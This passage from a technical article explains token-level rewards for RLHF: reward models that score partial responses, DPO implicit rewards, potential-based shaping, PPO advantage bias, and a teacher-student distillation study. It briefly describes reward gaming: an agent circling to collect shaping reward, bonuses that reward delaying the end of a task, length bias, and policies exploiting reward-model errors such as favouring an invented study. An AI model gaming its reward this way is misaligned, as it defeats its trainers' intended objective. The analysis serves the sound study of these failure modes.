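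In both terms, training changes only the earlier output and treats the later one as a fixed target. Nikulkov states that this protects accuracy on finished responses, but in most of the published results for lookahead consistency, accuracy was higher without fixed targets. At a weight of 0.1, for example, the reward model ranked 88.3% of full responses correctly with fixed targets and 90.8% without them. The final version used small weights, 0.1 for smoothness and 0.01 for lookahead consistency, because large weights on either term reduced accuracy.

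One test asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the response gave 10 instead of 8 as the seventh: 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 13, 21, 34. An ordinary reward model's output fluctuated throughout. The temporally coherent model was also trained only on whole responses, but its output fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct ones followed. Its output also fell when another response continued to an eleventh number.

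### Accuracy on whole and partial responses

Nikulkov also had reward models rank pairs when given only the first half of each response. The table compares an ordinary reward model, DPO's implicit reward and the temporally coherent model, all trained on the same preference data. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on full responses, then on first halves.

| Starting model | Ordinary | Implicit reward from DPO | Temporally coherent |
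|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9, 48.0 | 78.2, 73.6 | 84.2, 63.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3, 52.0 | 83.0, 77.8 | 90.4, 74.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5, 60.1 | 82.6, 78.3 | 93.6, 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6, 51.1 | 84.4, 79.8 | 92.5, 84.7 |

Most of the ordinary reward models did little better than chance on first halves. Nikulkov's summary describes an improvement from 50% to as much as 88.9%, but the ordinary counterpart of the model that reached 88.9% scored 60.1%. The smallest models gained much less, and at that size the implicit reward judged first halves better.

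The implicit reward is less accurate on full responses than an ordinary reward model. The gap was between 5.7 and 10.9 points across all seven starting models, and it was widest for the largest model. On RewardBench 2, the implicit reward from Qwen3 32B scored 52.0, compared with 73.4 for the ordinary model. RTO can avoid most of this loss of accuracy, since it worked as well when an ordinary reward model determined the total reward.

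Temporally coherent training changed accuracy on full responses by at most 0.6 points. Attention-based splitting loses no accuracy because it leaves the reward model unchanged. For segment rewards, the nearly equal PPO results with a single final score suggest that the loss of accuracy is small.

### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the earliest mistake in a maths solution, or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score combines the model's accuracy on faulty solutions with its accuracy on correct ones. Nikulkov trained a Llama 3.1 8B reward model on maths solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right.

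| Model | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Individual steps | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Individual steps | 73.5 |
| Temporally coherent, Llama 3.1 8B | Final answers | 44.9 |
| Implicit reward from DPO, Llama 3.1 8B | Final answers | 43.2 |
| Attention weights, Llama 3.1 8B | Final answers | 24.7 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model does nearly as well as the 72-billion one, so size does not explain its lead of almost 29 points over the temporally coherent model. Step labels seem to help a great deal, although some older models trained with them scored below 30. The temporally coherent model's attention weights located mistakes far less well than its outputs did. This supports the suspicion that attention-based rewards help PPO mainly by arriving earlier.

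The kind of training data also mattered. A temporally coherent model trained on general preference data scored only 23.7 on ProcessBench, even though it was good at predicting which of two half-finished responses people would prefer.

### One model for both rewards and values

In Nikulkov's PPO experiments, the policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, received a single reward at the end of each response, rather than using the changes in output as token rewards. The temporally coherent model supplied that reward. It also replaced or initialised the value model, since it predicts the final score from partial responses.

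A value model that started from an ordinary reward model took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, while the temporally coherent model was useful from the first step. Freezing the policy for the first 25 steps, to give an ordinary value model time to improve, gave worse results because the policy learned nothing from the data in those steps.

In the version that used the fewest computing resources, one frozen model served as both reward model and value model. Peak GPU memory fell by 27%, from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes, and each training step took 19% less time. The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy was 26% lower, while its score from a separate reward model was about the same as with ordinary PPO. The frozen model's predictions depend on responses continuing as they did in its training data, which becomes less true as the policy changes, but this caused no visible harm in these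 runs.

Gemini 3 Pro judged responses from ordinary PPO against those from a version in which a small LoRA adapter on the frozen model learned to predict values. On 1,000 prompts, it preferred the LoRA version's response 33.7% of the time and ordinary PPO's 34.3%. The rest were ties or depended on the order of the responses. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.85), though a sample this size could miss a true difference of up to about five points. The LoRA version saved as much memory as the frozen version, but its training steps took 2% longer than ordinary PPO's, which Nikulkov attributes to an inefficient implementation.

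## Does a token-level reward change what the policy learns, or only how fast?

Token-level rewards leave the best possible policy unchanged if they add up to the reward model's score for every response. In that case, giving some of the reward earlier affects only how PPO approaches that policy. Otherwise, the policy learns a different objective. However, a real PPO run stops short of the best possible policy, so timing alone can affect the result, as it did when Zhong and colleagues moved all of RTO's token rewards to the last token.

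### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping, which gives a learner extra rewards to guide it, can go wrong. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. They give every situation a number, its potential Φ, and add to each step the reward

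γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

When γ = 1, a learner that returns to the state it started from gains nothing overall from the added reward, because every rise in potential is lost on the way back. Ng and colleagues prove that rewards based on changes in potential never change which policy is best, and that any other kind of added reward can, without further assumptions about the task.

In text generation, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and γ is usually 1. Suppose a reward model can score partial responses, and it gives a three-token response scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 after each successive token. The potential is the score of the partial response, except that it is zero before the first token and after the response ends. The extra rewards are then 0.2, 0.7 and −0.9, and adding the final score of 0.4 to the last one gives −0.5.

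| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward at the end | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Differences between scores | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| The scores themselves | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Using the scores themselves as rewards favours longer responses. A fourth token that left the score at 0.4 would raise the sum of the scores to 1.9, while the differences would still add up to 0.4. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly warns that any bonus a learner can collect at every step can reward delaying the end of the task.

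The condition is simpler for text than for the bicycle task, because each partial response can be reached in only one way. Any token rewards that depend only on the text so far are then differences of a potential, which is their own running total. The only remaining requirement is that the total for a complete response equals the reward model's score, plus a constant that may differ between prompts. If it does, switching to token rewards shifts every policy's objective by the same amount, with or without a KL penalty, so the optimal policy π* doesn't change.

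The guarantee also requires the potential to stay fixed. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a model's prediction of the remaining length as a potential, and notes that the guarantee no longer directly applies if the potential changes along with the policy.

### The same gradient with different noise

PPO judges a token by the rewards from that token onwards. With differences, these add up to

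r(x, y) − Φ(tokens before this one)

The second term is the same whichever token the policy writes next, so it cannot favour one token over another. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that such shaping leaves every policy's true advantages unchanged.

Suppose the partial response above, which scores 0.9, has two equally likely endings, A with a final score of 1.2 and B with a final score of 0.4. The policy has one adjustable number for each ending. The table shows how much a single sample changes A's number when there is no value model.

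| | Sample ends in A | Sample ends in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward at the end | +0.60 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Differences between scores | +0.15 | +0.25 | +0.20 |

The average push is the same, but the differences make it much less noisy. A poor partial score would make it noisier.

PPO's value model is meant to remove the same noise. If the potential exactly equals the expected final score, the expected future shaped reward is zero at every token, so the value model has nothing left to predict. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a related result for learners that store an estimated value for each action. These learners make the same updates whether the potential is used to shape their rewards or to set their initial estimates.

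### Why PPO may still learn something different

With λ = 1, the expected gradient is correct however bad the value model is. With λ below 1, PPO gives less weight to later temporal-difference errors, and mistakes in the value model bias the gradient. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise because more samples reduce only the noise.

Suppose the first token of a 100-token response raises the partial score by 0.7 and the last token lowers it by 0.5, so the final score is 0.2. Early in training, the value model might predict zero everywhere. With λ = 1, the first token's advantage is 0.2 whether PPO receives the final score as a single reward or the change in partial score at each token. With λ = 0.95, the advantage is 0.001 with the single reward and 0.697 with the per-token changes. In the second case, PPO reinforces the first token because it raised the partial score, almost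 regardless of the final score. A value model that had learned the expected future rewards would remove this discrepancy.

In a real example from Nikulkov, a response to a question about Italy's capital continued past "Rome" with "also known as The Eternal City". The partial score fell at first, then partly recovered once the added words proved true. With λ below 1 and a poor value model, PPO would penalise the start of the addition more than the final score justifies.

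A potential that suits one policy may harm another. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a review of methods for training reasoning models, cites an experiment in which shaping the reward with another policy's value function was harmful.

Averaging over tokens can also change the objective. If the trainer divides each response's total reward by its length, a three-token response with a score of 0.4 receives 0.13, more than the 0.10 received by a nine-token response with a score of 0.9. Some trainers instead divide each response's loss by its length. Subtracting a partial score of 0.9 then becomes a penalty of 0.45 for a two-token response but 0.09 for a ten-token one, so shaping favours the longer response unless the value model compensates.

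Clipping causes a smaller discrepancy. The expected gradients match only while the policy being updated is still the one that generated the batch. After that, clipping removes the gradient from some tokens depending on the sign of their advantage, and shaping can change that sign. In the example with two endings and no value model, B has an advantage of 0.4 with a single reward but −0.5 with differences.

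### What each method's rewards add up to

Some of the methods in the previous two sections keep the reward model's objective, others replace or change it, and the rest keep it only under an assumption.

| Source of the token rewards | Total for a response | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between partial scores | Reward model's score | Kept |
| Shares based on attention | Reward model's score | Kept, but PPO may misjudge tokens |
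| DPO policy, with the total reset | Reward model's score | Kept |
| DPO policy alone | Score minus a constant for the prompt, if the DPO policy is optimal | Kept under that assumption |
| Labels from edits or marked passages | Sum of the labels | Replaced |
| Segment scores learned from preferences | Sum of the segment scores | Replaced |
| Critique marks plus a final score | Score plus the marks | Changed |

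*RED* scores partial responses with the output layer of an ordinary reward model, without further training. In theory, using these scores as a potential doesn't change which policy is optimal, since this holds for any fixed potential. But these scores are mostly noise, which the value model has to learn and cancel.

Dividing a response's reward among its tokens by attention weight may change what the policy learns, even though the shares add up to the original reward. Chan and colleagues offer a proof that their method is potential-based shaping, which would leave the optimal policy unchanged. However, their potential depends on the finished response's score and attention weights, which the text so far does not determine. A different ending can therefore change the rewards of earlier tokens, and PPO does not credit the ending for that change.

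Suppose the policy has written an opening and must choose between two one-token endings:

| Ending | Whole response's score | Attention on the ending | Reward for the ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| B | 0.5 | 90% | 0.45 |

The policy would learn to write B, although A is the better response. Giving half of the score at the end, as the method allows, raises the rewards to 0.55 for A and 0.475 for B, so the policy would learn to write A instead. Chan and colleagues' policies usually improved, so such reversals may be uncommon.

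*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) divides the score among tokens with SHAP and LIME, two methods that explain a model's output as a sum of contributions from its inputs. Unlike attention shares, these contributions can be negative. The paper argues that using them as rewards preserves the optimal policy, and it reports faster training. However, a contribution that depends on later tokens can mislead PPO in the same way.

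A DPO policy's token rewards add up to the true reward, minus a constant that depends on the prompt, only if the policy is exactly optimal. In practice, this implicit reward is less accurate than an ordinary reward model, so it is better to treat it as another learned objective with its own errors. Making the token rewards add up to an ordinary reward model's score instead removes the need to assume that the policy is optimal.

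### Over-optimisation with token rewards

Token-level rewards that leave the objective unchanged also preserve the reward model's mistakes. The optimal policy still favours the overrated response with the invented study, however the trainer divides the score among the tokens. If the token-level rewards speed up training, the policy may learn to favour that response sooner.

Replacing the objective could remove that mistake, for example if a labeller checks the study against a database. But it also introduces the labeller's own errors, and small ones add up over a long response. With a bias of 0.05 per token, a response that is 100 tokens longer gets 5 more reward, which at β = 1 multiplies its odds relative to the shorter response by 148.

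The cleanest test would be to train two policies against the same reward model, one with a single reward and one with differences, and track a gold evaluator's score well past its peak. Neither Chan and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues report such a test in their main experiments.

Nikulkov's PPO runs come closest to testing this. They used λ = 1 and applied the KL penalty separately from the rewards. In the version with a frozen value model, each token's advantage was therefore the final score minus the partial score before that token. Rewarding each token with the change in partial score, without a value model, would give the same advantage. At a given KL divergence, a separate reward model trained on largely different data scored the policies trained with partial scores higher than the ordinary PPO policy.

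This is encouraging, but both reward models were built on Llama 3.1 8B and may share errors. Training also lasted only one epoch. A higher score at the same KL divergence does not guarantee better responses, as Gao and colleagues' runs with a KL penalty showed. The same doubt applies to Chan and colleagues' results on film reviews.

The evidence on repetition is even weaker. Yin and colleagues report a single example, a repeated sentence about earthquakes, which cannot establish how often token rewards cause repetition.

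### A teacher and a student with the same data

Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, asked what a token-level reward adds when it contains no new information. They took a reasoning model, sampled 16 solutions to each of 1,000 maths problems, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a copy of the model, the teacher, for many steps on this fixed batch. A second copy, the student, started from the same original model and used the same solutions, but learned from the token signal

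log(π_teacher(token)/π_start(token))

This has the same form as a DPO policy's token reward. To train the student, it was normalised and used as the advantage in PPO's clipped objective, with no value model.

The student often matched or slightly beat the teacher. Across five maths tests, the best teacher built on Qwen3-4B averaged 72.9% and its student 73.3%. For Nanbeige4-3B, the averages were 76.7% and 77.7%. Some larger gains may only have reflected a badly tuned teacher. In one test, a student scored 65.1% and its teacher 61.0%, but weakening the teacher's KL control raised the teacher's score to 67.6%, which its student did not beat.

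The clearer benefit was a smaller KL divergence at the same accuracy. The table shows results for Nanbeige4-3B on problems from a math competition, using a teacher trained with a softer form of clipping.

| Policy | Accuracy | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.9% | 0 |
| Teacher, 60 steps | 68.1% | 0.016 |
| Student, 16 steps | 68.3% | 0.009 |
| Teacher, 120 steps | 70.2% | 0.023 |
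| Student, 20 steps | 70.2% | 0.017 |
| Student, 32 steps with a KL penalty | 70.2% | 0.014 |
| Student, 32 steps | 73.3% | 0.026 |

At 70.2% accuracy, the student's KL divergence was 26% to 39% lower than the teacher's. Chen and colleagues conclude that much of the teacher's movement was drift that did not improve accuracy, though they acknowledge that their objective is not guaranteed to remove it. They also used this competition to choose their settings, so the accuracies may be slightly inflated.

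The lower KL divergence mattered more over several rounds with fresh solutions. After two rounds, a Qwen3-4B student averaged 73.6% on three tests with a KL divergence of 0.026. Training teachers twice in a row without a student gave an average of 74.0% with a KL divergence of 0.054. A third round raised the student's average to 76.4%.

These results do not isolate the effect of giving rewards token by token, because the comparisons do not include a student that receives the teacher's total for each solution as a single reward. The labels also came from checking answers, so there was no preference reward model whose errors the policy could exploit.

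The fourth round shows how a token signal can introduce a preference that isn't in the labels, which depended only on the final answer. Chen and colleagues replaced the starting model in the formula with the weaker student from the first round, which wrote shorter solutions. The new student's average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 79.3%, but its solutions became much longer and its KL divergence rose from 0.037 to 0.062. The team suspects that moving the policy away from the weaker student also moved it away from short solutions.
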